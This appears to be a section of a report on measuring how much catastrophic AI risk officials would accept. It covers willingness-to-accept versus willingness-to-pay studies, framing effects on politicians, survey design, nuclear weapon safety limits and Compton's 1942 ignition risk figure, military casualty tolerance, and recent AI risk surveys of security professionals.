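Reference points can lag behind events. Tversky and Kahneman describe a racegoer who has lost $140 during the afternoon and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1. A racegoer who has accepted the loss sees a chance to win $140 or lose another $10, but one who still compares outcomes with the money he started the day with sees a chance to break even, and is more likely to bet. Long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. An official whose country has just lost its lead in AI may still judge outcomes against that lead, and may accept a risk of catastrophe that she would have refused while her country was ahead.

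### Accepting a risk and paying to remove it

Economists have measured a related effect by comparing selling prices with buying prices. In a typical experiment, some people receive a coffee mug and say how much they would want for it, and others say how much they would pay to get one. The first figure is called willingness to accept and the second willingness to pay.

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to the siting of nuclear waste. On average, willingness to accept was 7.17 times willingness to pay, and the median ratio was 2.60. Some very large ratios raised the average, even after the review excluded a ratio of 2,858 from an experiment on salmonella. Ratios were highest for health, safety and public goods, lower for ordinary private goods, and lowest for things that resembled money.

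Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found the same broad pattern, with a ratio of 3.28 overall, 5.09 for health and safety, and 6.23 for environmental goods. They used the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme values and is probably part of the reason their overall ratio is lower than the older review's. Neither review attributes the gap to hypothetical questions alone. Methods that reward honest answers, such as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, were associated with larger gaps in the older review and smaller ones in the newer.

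Even these ratios may understate the true ratio for safety. Horowitz and McConnell note that a few studies dropped respondents who would not accept the trade under any condition, and they left out one study because 81% of its respondents gave that answer. Researchers also can't ask a person for one price and multiply to get the other. In two experiments that recorded both what each person would pay and what they would accept, the correlations between the two prices were only 0.35 and 0.24.

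#### Why the two prices differ

Loss aversion is the usual explanation. If people feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the owner of a mug will want twice its worth to sell it. A buyer who treats the payment as ordinary spending will offer the mug's full worth, so the ratio of selling price to buying price is 2. A buyer who feels the payment as a loss will offer only half the mug's worth, which raises the ratio to 4. Loss aversion of this strength could therefore produce the ratios found for ordinary goods, but probably not the ratios of 5 or more found for health and safety.

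Standard economics can also explain the gap without psychology. People can pay only what they have, but they can demand any sum. A country that is six months ahead of its rival can't offer more than six months of its lead for a safer system, but it could demand a ten-year lead before accepting a more dangerous one. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can also be large when what is at stake has no good substitute, which is true of a life but not of a mug. This explanation fits the pattern across goods well, but it doesn't explain the gap for mugs, since a mug has little effect on anyone's income.

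Inexperience may also widen the gap between the price people ask and the price they offer. Few have ever sold some of their safety, and a person in an unfamiliar market may ask for too much and offer too little to avoid a bad bargain. Tuncel and Hammitt's findings support this explanation, since gaps were smaller among people who had experience of valuing the good in real markets or through repeated trials. Horowitz and McConnell, however, found only mixed evidence that repetition narrows the gap.

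All three explanations are probably partly right, and they require different responses. Practice questions should reduce the part of the effect that comes from unfamiliarity. The part that comes from a lack of substitutes needs no correction, because no benefit does in fact replace the people who die.

#### Which price to use

When a decision would expose the public to a danger they are now safe from, willingness to accept is the appropriate measure, because people would be giving up safety they already have. Horowitz and McConnell repeat economist Jack Knetsch's complaint that policy analysts tend to use willingness to pay even where the environment can only get worse. If willingness to accept is five times willingness to pay, analysts who make that mistake would count the lost safety at a fifth of its value. The maximum acceptable risk is also a measure of what people would accept, not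 what they would pay.

If people already live with the danger, it is more natural to ask what they would give up to reduce it. But with AI, the starting point can be in dispute. A company that releases a risky system before consulting anyone could say that the risk is now normal, and that the question is how much the public would pay to remove it. It would be odd if acting first lowered the value placed on other people's safety, so the starting point should be the last situation that the public or its representatives agreed to.

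### One AI decision in four versions

Suppose a country is a year ahead of its rival in AI for cyber operations. A new system would keep that lead, and without the system the rival would catch up. The yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people is 0.08% without the system and 0.1% with it. A researcher could put this decision to an official in at least four ways.

| Version | Question |
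|---|---|
| Accepting risk | "Deploying the system would keep your country's lead but add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Would you deploy it?" |
| Giving up a lead | "Your country has deployed the system, which keeps its lead. Withdrawing it would give up the lead but take 0.02 percentage points off the yearly risk of catastrophe. Would you withdraw it?" |
| Total risk | "Deploying the system would keep your country's lead. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.1%, compared with 0.08% otherwise. Would you deploy it?" |
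| Risk over a century | "Deploying the system would keep your country's lead. The risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years would be 9.5%, compared with 7.7% otherwise. Would you deploy it?" |

Real officials would probably end up with the system in some of the four cases but not others, whereas an official who cared only about the lead and the risk would end up with it in all four or in none.

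More respondents should end up with the system when they are asked to give up a lead than when they are asked to accept a risk. The added risk counts as a loss in the risk version, while in the other version the lost lead is the loss and the extra safety is only a gain. The difference may be smaller than in the mug experiments, because the word "keep" in the risk version already makes refusing feel like a loss. Changing the wording to "gain a lead" would separate the two versions more sharply. National polls that set AI safety against a US lead also have to choose a starting point.

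The effect of giving total risk instead of added risk is harder to predict. An official who reacts only to the size of the number will worry less about an added risk of 0.02% than a total risk of 0.1%. But prospect theory predicts the opposite if the official treats the 0.02% as a new danger where there was none before. Under the weighting formula given earlier, a rise from zero to 0.02% counts as about 0.28%, whereas a rise from 0.08% to 0.1% adds only about 0.12 percentage points of weight. That formula is unreliable for such small probabilities, so only a pilot study could show which tendency is stronger. Saying that the system raises the risk by a quarter is equally accurate and would probably alarm people most.

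Asking about total risk creates another problem if the official has to name a limit. If she says the total must not exceed 0.05% a year, she has ruled out both options, since the risk is 0.08% even without the system. She may have meant 0.05 percentage points of *added* risk, a limit the system would easily meet. Researchers should therefore always state the existing risk.

Officials should be more cautious when they see the risk over a century. If each year carries the same independent risk *r*, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

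1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred years is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. This is slightly less than the 10% given by multiplying 0.1% by 100, which double-counts futures with more than one catastrophe. The same decision can therefore be described as a risk of 0.02% or 9.5%, which is 475 times as large.

Few people can convert risks between time periods in their heads, so a limit stated for one period can be startling when converted to another. An official who would accept a 1% risk every year would be accepting a 63% risk over a century, while one who would accept 1% over a century has a yearly limit of about 0.01%. But the longer period isn't automatically fairer. No AI system is likely to stay in service for a hundred years, and it makes little sense to weigh a century of risk against a lead over rivals that may last one year. For a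 system with a ten-year life, the question should give both the risk and the benefits over ten years. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the ten-year risk is about 1%.

Descriptions of safeguards need similar care. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. A developer could say that a safeguard halves the risk of catastrophe, or that it eliminates the risk from terrorists and leaves an equal risk of losing control of the AI. The second description would probably win more approval, even though the total risk is the same.

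### Whether expertise protects

Wording seems to sway even doctors, who make grave decisions for a living. Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, but in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when the researchers gave the probability of living instead of dying. It was also more attractive when they named the treatments than when they left them unidentified. An AI survey could test for an effect of naming by calling the system "a new technology" in half of the questionnaires.

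Elected politicians are closer to the people an AI survey would need. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Its *Supporting Materials* give the share of each group that chose the gamble.

| Group | Lives saved | Lives lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
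| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The wording therefore swayed politicians at least as much as citizens, and politicians were more willing to take the gamble overall. A version meant to make them feel more accountable had no clear effect. The effect of wording on politicians was largest in Canada, at 45 points, and smallest in Israel, at 16, but only 29 Israeli politicians took part and their result was not statistically significant. In other experiments, Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians stuck more than citizens did to the policy presented as the status quo. Politicians were also more willing to put another $100 million into a disappointing loan programme, with 84% in favour compared with 71% of citizens. This suggests that the wording about withdrawing a deployed system would affect politicians especially strongly.

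Linde and Vis (2017, *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*) studied Dutch members of parliament and gave some of their choices real payoffs. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the way prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. Vis and Stolwijk (2022, *In "A League of Their Own?"*) found that politicians' attitude to risk still depended on whether outcomes were gains or losses, but that they were less prone to overweight very small probabilities. This second finding is mildly encouraging for questions about rare catastrophes. Linde and Vis also found that the politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. A minister may therefore see a delay to an AI system mainly as a loss of votes, even if the question mentions only security.

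Other studies had similar findings. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) concluded from an experiment with elected politicians that framing effects don't disappear with expertise. Vis and Stolwijk compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students and found their judgements largely similar. They also cite a meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer, in which elites and the public mostly responded alike to the same experimental treatments. Where they differed, it tended to be in their attitudes, and largely because elites are older, more educated and more often male.

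None of these people were answering questions about their own specialism under normal working conditions, with staff to check the figures and colleagues to object. Experiments on security professionals come closer. But without evidence to the contrary, a survey designer should assume that senior officials are about as sensitive to wording as everyone else.

### What a survey designer can do

Researchers can guard against wording effects by randomly assigning people different wordings and comparing their answers. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, also urge researchers to use several versions of a story, since an effect found with one may be specific to that version. An AI survey could present the same risk to officials in stories about cyber-defence, intelligence analysis and drug discovery.

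Random assignment works poorly with senior officials because there are so few of them. If a researcher splits 40 officials into two groups of 20, a true difference of 29 percentage points, about the size that Klein and colleagues found, would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. Asking every official the question in both directions, in random order and with other questions in between, is better. Some will remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, so the researcher should also compare the first answers alone.

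A single neutral wording would be simpler, but it may not exist. Gaines tried a third version that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved. The share of people who chose the certain option was higher than in either one-sided version, not between the two.

When the two wordings produce different answers, the researcher should report both. For example, an official might accept up to 0.02 percentage points of added yearly risk to keep a lead, but give up the same lead only for a reduction of at least 0.1 points. The average, 0.06, describes neither decision. For a system not yet deployed, the relevant limit is 0.02, and the 0.1 figure measures how reluctant the official would be to reverse the decision later.

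The researcher can then show her the two answers and ask her to reconcile them. This works well when one option is plainly better. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two separate choices between gambles, and 73% picked a combination that was $10 worse than another available one, whatever happened. When they showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

Choices between risk and benefit rarely have such an obvious answer. Kahneman later recalled that Tversky had found the disease effect among public-health officials too and that, as Gaines retells it, they met the contradiction with "embarrassed silence". They could see that their answers were inconsistent, but not which one was right. An interviewer can help by describing neither option as a change. The official would say whether she would rather govern a country with a year's lead and a yearly risk of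 0.1% or one with no lead and a yearly risk of 0.08%. If she still wants to treat deployment and withdrawal differently, she may have a good reason. For example, allies might rely on the system by the time withdrawal is considered, or she may think it worse to create a danger than to leave one in place.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

Some critics think this effort is wasted. They argue that an official has no limit to measure if she has never considered how much risk of catastrophe a lead in AI is worth. She makes one up during the interview from cues in the question, so a different question produces a different limit. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. The economist Jerry Hausman has criticized contingent valuation on similar grounds. An OECD chapter on such surveys quotes his view that respondents "invent their answers on the fly" and that having no number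 is better than having one of theirs.

One reply is that the answers people construct have some basis. Wording shifts them in directions that researchers can predict, which would not happen if people answered at random. Some features also stay the same despite the shifts, as the ranking of illnesses did in the Norwegian study of starting values.

A second reply is to accept that officials construct their preferences as they answer, and to help them do it well. A judge's sentence isn't arbitrary just because she had no view on it before hearing the case. Similarly, an official who has seen the risk by year and by decade, answered in both directions and explained the discrepancy has formed a judgement she can defend. But the interviewer might steer her towards that judgement, so different interviewers should question different officials, and researchers should check whether the results depend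 on who asked.

Having no number, as Hausman prefers, also carries a risk. The official will still have to decide about the system, probably from a briefing paper that uses a single, untested wording. Asking her beforehand at least shows how much that wording could affect her decision.

Still, the objection is sometimes correct, and a researcher can tell when by checking how much an official's answers vary with the wording. If her yearly limit stays between 0.01% and 0.1% under every wording, she has no precise tolerance, but she has clearly rejected a risk of 1%. If it ranges from 0.001% to 10%, the researcher should report that she has no stable limit for this decision, and no government should base a rule on the average of her answers.

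## Evidence from defence

Officials can put off saying how much risk they would accept, but engineers who design nuclear weapons need a number to work to, so the US armed forces have written down limits on accidental nuclear explosions since the 1950s. The most famous limit on a catastrophe is older and much less certain. According to a magazine article, it helped decide whether the United States would build the atomic bomb.

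### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, when a few physicists were discussing bomb designs at Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could burn up the whole atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that could make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, another member of the group, who did his own calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

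Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They assumed the more dangerous case wherever the physics was uncertain. The losses were still larger, though at about 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times the gains. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, and concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins".

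Converting the safety margin of 1.6 into a probability would require an estimate of the chance that the physics was wrong by that much, and nobody made one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that no risk figure can be derived from the 1946 calculation. The 1946 report does mention a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work.

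In a 1959 feature in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would not have gone ahead if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above about three in a million. The calculated figure, she wrote, was "slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Taken literally, it means that Compton compared a risk estimate with a risk tolerance before deciding.

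It is unclear whether Compton gave the figure attributed to him, and Bethe offered two different explanations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, when Kent asked him through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he apparently never corrected an article that made him look as though he had gambled with everyone's life. That is a fair inference, but Compton had only about three years to object before he died in 1962.

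The evidence that anyone *applied* the limit during the war is very weak. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen his calculation or Konopinski's better one. None of these accounts cites a wartime document containing the figure, and no known calculation produced an estimate that Compton could have compared with it. His 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, gives no number and describes a stricter standard, that nobody should build the bombs unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That view implies a limit of zero or close to it. Compton probably accepted the physicists' assurances in 1942 and attached a number to them much later.

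By the first test, in July 1945, the physicists were joking about the danger. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi taking bets on whether a successful test would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked this at first but later decided it had calmed people's nerves.

People have continued to cite the figure since then, and it inspired the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, a survey project. Horgan's article misquotes the figure as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

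If Compton did mean it, the break-even formula implies that he thought the end of human life was about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive, he would have been accepting about 7,000 expected deaths, which was few by the standards of that war. His view of what would happen if he refused is harder to determine. Ord notes that a secret German test could have set off the same disaster, so stopping the American project would not have removed the danger.

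Ord also doubts that the physicists' calculations could have supported such a small number. They worked in secret, without outside review, and they wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would release the energy of 5 megatons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If the ignition calculation had a 1% chance of containing an equally serious mistake, the chance of ignition given such a mistake would have to be below 0.03% to keep the total risk below three in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could have known that. Teller later told Web of Stories that he was glad others had checked the question again after the war, though this was too late to inform the decision.

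### Limits on accidental nuclear explosions

The limits on weapon accidents have a much clearer history. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) set limits on how often a nuclear weapon could go off by accident and explains where its numbers came from. It started from an Army study of the major disasters that had struck the United States in the previous fifty years. The Army had used the deaths and damage from each disaster to work out what size of nuclear explosion it resembled. The country had survived these disasters, so the Army reasoned that the country could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. For peacetime, the Army cut the rate to about a tenth of that.

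Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, gives the resulting limits as 1 in 100,000 a year for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and 1 in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. These apply to the whole stockpile, whereas a designer needs a limit for a single weapon. If *A* is the acceptable number of accidents a year, *N* the number of weapons and *T* the years each spends in the stockpile, the limit for one weapon over its lifetime is

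*P* = *A* × *T* / *N*.

For an illustrative stockpile of 1,000 hydrogen bombs with a ten-year life, an *A* of 1 in 100,000 gives a *P* of 1 in 10 million. The Special Weapons Project recommended the same figure for most weapons in storage, based on its own hypothetical stockpile. If the stockpile grew to 10,000 bombs, each would have to be ten times safer to keep the national risk the same.

For large weapons that were ready for use, the report accepted a risk of 2 in 100,000, 200 times as high. It argued that the country had to accept some risk to be able to retaliate, and that too many safety features could make a weapon fail when needed. This figure is a tolerance in the full sense because the report gives the benefit that justified the higher risk.

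But the reasoning from past disasters is poor. Americans had survived floods and earthquakes but had never agreed to them in exchange for anything. The report acknowledges that people treat natural disasters as unavoidable and would blame the military and scientists for a nuclear one. It also warns that an enemy might attack during the confusion, or that American forces might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Yet the limits count only the damage from the explosion and leave out any attack that followed, which is the only way an accident could have led to a global catastrophe.

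By the late 1960s, agencies were using safety figures that meant different things. It was often unclear whether a probability covered one weapon or all of them, whether it covered a year or a lifetime, and whether it included the chance of the accident itself. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, resolved these ambiguities by issuing criteria that, according to Weaver, are still essentially in force.

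| Condition | Highest acceptable probability of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the signal that prepares the weapon for arming | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| A crash, fire or other abnormal environment, before that signal | 1 in a million per accident or exposure |
| The weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash | Below 1 in a million per event |

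The one-in-a-million figures apply once an accident has happened, so the total risk also depends on how many accidents there are. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. If 30 accidents each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the combined chance would be about 1 in 33,000. Similarly, an AI developer that promised to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in a million for each serious security breach would also need to state how many breaches it expected before anyone could estimate the total risk.

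Engineers could not verify the limit from observed outcomes. To be 95% sure from trials alone that a weapon met it, they would have to put about three million weapons through accidents without a nuclear explosion. A clean record over a few dozen accidents is weak evidence, and some of those accidents came close to a nuclear explosion. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, three of the four safety mechanisms failed or were activated by the fall, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

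Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety, turned to design instead. They burned circuit boards and found that the boards could melt and connect wires meant to stay apart. From about 1970 they surrounded the critical components with barriers that electricity could cross only through switches called strong links, which accidental signals should not be able to operate. If each of two strong links fails in fewer than one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million.

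The calculation depends on the switches failing independently. If one accident in 10,000 is violent enough to defeat both switches together, the true risk is at least 100 times the limit. Still, engineers can crush and burn a switch in a laboratory until they understand how it fails. Nobody can yet break an advanced AI system into parts, measure how often each fails and multiply the results. A government could set a one-in-a-million limit for AI, but it would lack the kind of evidence that makes the limit usable for warheads.

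Copying the limit in Walske's criteria would also mean adopting a number whose justification is obscure. The criteria don't explain why the limit is one in a million rather than one in 100,000. Safety has competed with other aims. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads because the switch might stop the warheads from working, and a Department of Defense manual calls for safer designs only as far as is "consistent with cost and operational feasibility". We can't infer from the limit how bad officials thought an accidental explosion would be without knowing what they thought they would lose by choosing a stricter one.

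### Who may accept a risk

For ordinary military equipment, the US Defense Department uses a table instead of a single limit. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sorts each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how probable it is over the system's life. The probabilities below are the example values in the standard's appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
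|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who can accept it. Under the acquisition rules the standard refers to, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. A Serious risk needs approval from the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a High risk needs approval from the top acquisition official of the Army, Navy or other component. Someone who represents the system's users must also agree to any Serious or High risk.

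Suppose a new vehicle has a fault with a 1 in 500 chance of killing a crew member during its service life. A death counts as catastrophic and the probability as occasional, so the risk is High. If engineers add a safeguard that reduces the chance to 1 in 5,000, the risk becomes Serious and a less senior official can accept it. This gives programme managers a good reason to pay for safeguards, since lowering the risk level can save them from having to seek more senior approval.

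The table doesn't specify when the official should sign. It sets no level of risk that everyone must refuse, and it doesn't require her to weigh the risk against a stated benefit. Two executives could decide differently about the same High risk and both comply with the standard. The standard also doesn't explain why the line between Serious and High is 1 in 1,000 for a possible death. It does well to make a named person responsible, and most AI developers' decisions could also benefit from this.

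This classification would work badly for global catastrophes, because its top severity category, "catastrophic", begins at one death or $10 million of damage. An AI system with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing 10 million people would be rated catastrophic in severity and improbable in likelihood. That makes the risk Medium, so a programme manager could accept it. The vehicle fault, with a 1 in 500 chance of killing one person, would have to go to the top acquisition official. Yet the AI system's expected death toll is 5 and the vehicle fault's is 0.002, so the less senior official would be accepting 2,500 times as many expected deaths.

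The standard was designed with vehicles and aircraft in mind, and it lets a component of the department approve a different table. A table for AI would need several more columns for severity and several more rows for probabilities below one in a million.

### How many deaths a mission is worth

An institution's rules may not match the views of the people in it. In 1998 and 1999, nearly 5,000 Americans were asked in a survey for the highest number of US military deaths that would be acceptable to achieve each of three goals. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi report the answers in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). The table shows the averages for senior or rising military officers, influential civilians and the general public.

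| Mission | Military officers | Civilian elites | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |
| Stop Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |

These answers suggest that the public would accept more deaths than the officers would, at least when people are surveyed in advance. Many politicians at the time believed instead that the public would turn against any war in which Americans died. Officers also distinguished much more sharply between missions. They would accept 61 times as many deaths for Taiwan as for Congo, while the public would accept only about three times as many. Perhaps officers had thought harder about the purpose of each war. They may also have doubted that stabilising foreign governments was a proper job for the armed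 forces, and they were more likely to know the people who would die.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. A few very large answers can pull up an average, particularly in the smaller groups. The question also began by listing the American dead in earlier conflicts, from 43 in Somalia to about 400,000 in the Second World War. Those numbers gave respondents a sense of scale but may well have anchored them, as the starting values did in the Norwegian study of illness. After reading them, a respondent could regard almost anything in between as moderate.

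The wording also assumes success, since it asks about deaths acceptable "to achieve this goal". In *Success Matters* (2005/06), a study of opinion on the Iraq war, Gelpi, Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that Americans' tolerance for casualties depends above all on whether they expect to win. Designers of an AI survey also have to choose whether to present the benefit as certain. It is easier for respondents to accept a risk for a system that *will* keep their country's lead than for one that only might.

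These answers can't be converted directly into a limit for AI risk. Officers would accept 17,425 deaths to defend Taiwan, which is about the expected number of deaths from a 0.17% chance of killing 10 million people. But a general who accepts 17,425 deaths expects them to occur over months, during which he can change his plans or give up. The AI risk would most likely kill no one, but it might kill all 10 million at once, with no opportunity to stop halfway. Soldiers have also joined an organisation that may send them into danger, while most of the 10 million would not have. An officer could therefore sincerely give the answer in the table and consistently reject a 0.17% risk of the catastrophe.

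### Choices about using nuclear weapons

Experiments on the use of nuclear weapons involve harm closer in scale to an AI catastrophe. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles, and the nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. When the conventional strike was equally likely to succeed, fewer than a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Most people would evidently set aside their objection to nuclear weapons if a nuclear strike were sufficiently more effective.

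Sagan and Valentino varied the number of deaths in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), again with a sample of the American public. In a hypothetical war with Iran, respondents chose between a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% still preferred it when it would kill 2 million. Support fell by 8 percentage points when the death toll rose twentyfold, much as payments for waterfowl hardly changed when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

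Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments on the public in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and found people willing to support nuclear strikes in all four countries. None of these samples was made up of the people who would make the decision. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), examined records of war games that American officials and other strategic experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The contrast doesn't prove that leaders are more cautious than voters, because war games differ from surveys in almost every respect, including how long people have to think and whether colleagues can argue with them. But it does mean that predicting what officials would accept from a public survey is unsafe.

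These experiments also leave out the risk that matters most for AI, which is that a choice might destroy the decision-maker's own country or the world. Neither al-Qaeda in the first scenario nor Iran in the second could reply with nuclear weapons, so respondents only had to weigh a mission's chances and its victims. Casualty surveys measure how many expected losses people will tolerate for a goal, and the warhead criteria limit accidents in devices that engineers understand well. Apart from Compton's doubtful remark, none of this defence evidence gives the highest chance of a global catastrophe that anyone would accept.

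### How security professionals respond to probabilities

Anyone who asks officials that question must express the risk in words or numbers, and intelligence agencies have long argued about which is better. Many analysts prefer phrases such as "unlikely" because they fear that a number would sound more scientific than it is and encourage leaders to take bold risks. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the probabilities stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information before deciding.

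Researchers should therefore use numbers in an AI survey, and should not compare its results with those of a survey that used words. If officials accept a "remote" risk of catastrophe but refuse a 1% risk, they may take "remote" to mean far below 1%. The second finding supports giving officials Pauker and Kassirer's third option, to test before deciding. Otherwise, researchers might conclude that officials have a low tolerance for risk when they only want more evidence.

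However, participants became more overconfident when they had to quantify their own judgements, and the effect was strongest among those whose judgements were worst. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) measures overconfidence on a much larger scale, using more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. About two minutes of training improved their judgements.

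Such tests measure calibration, or how well a person's probabilities match what turns out to be true, not how much risk the person would accept. But poor calibration can distort the answers to a question about risk tolerance if officials have to estimate the risk themselves. Suppose an official says she would deploy an AI system because she is 99% sure it is safe. If she is as overconfident as Friedman's participants, the real risk could be many times the 1% she believes she is accepting, and her decision would make her seem more tolerant of risk than she is. When the question states the risk, as the cyber-defence example does, her answer depends much less on how well she estimates it.

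## Surveys of officials and experts about AI risk

In September 2025, a member of an internet forum proposed polling US security officials about the level of extinction risk at which they would act. A year later, a think tank published a survey that asked how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

### A poll proposed on a forum

*The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defends the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. In the comments, a user called davekasten argued that p(doom) matters much more to that community than to policymakers, and was close to commissioning a poll of US national security officials. The poll would ask which measures they would support "at percent X of total human extinction". Davekasten suspected that the government would send in the FBI if it really believed AI companies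 had a 25% chance of killing everyone.

The 25% figure is a guess about how a government would behave, but the proposed question has the advantage of tying a probability to an action. Its answers would need careful reading, though, because each measure has its own threshold. Suppose a measure costs *C* in lost benefit and removes a fraction *f* of the risk. In the notation used earlier, going ahead without it is worth *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*) on average, and going ahead with it is worth *B* − *C* − (1 − *f*)*p*(*B* + *L*). The measure is worthwhile when

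*p* > *C* / (*f*(*B* + *L*)).

A complete halt loses the whole benefit, so *C* = *B*. If it also removes all the risk, *f* = 1 and the formula gives the break-even probability, which is 0.1% for an official who values the benefit at 1 and the loss at 999. For the same official, an audit that loses 1% of the benefit and removes half the risk is worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%. If the poll found that she supports audits at 0.01%, that would not mean she considers a 0.01% risk unacceptable. Only her answer about a halt would approximate her risk tolerance, and even then her threshold for supporting a halt would double to 0.2% if rivals carried on and the halt removed only half the risk.

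Another user offered to help find money for the poll. Davekasten replied that the big challenge would be getting officials to respond. Former officials would probably be easier to survey, but it was unclear how well their answers would predict what current officials believe.

### The AI Risk Barometer

About three weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, announced a survey of national security professionals, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organisation. According to the announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), one aim was to learn about "policymakers' risk appetites given tradeoffs", or their risk tolerance. The announcement does not mention the forum proposal.

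Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the results in September 2026. The institute had invited 350 people through its professional networks and other participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the questionnaire, which took 30 to 50 minutes, and received $150 each. Sixteen of them answered in an interview.

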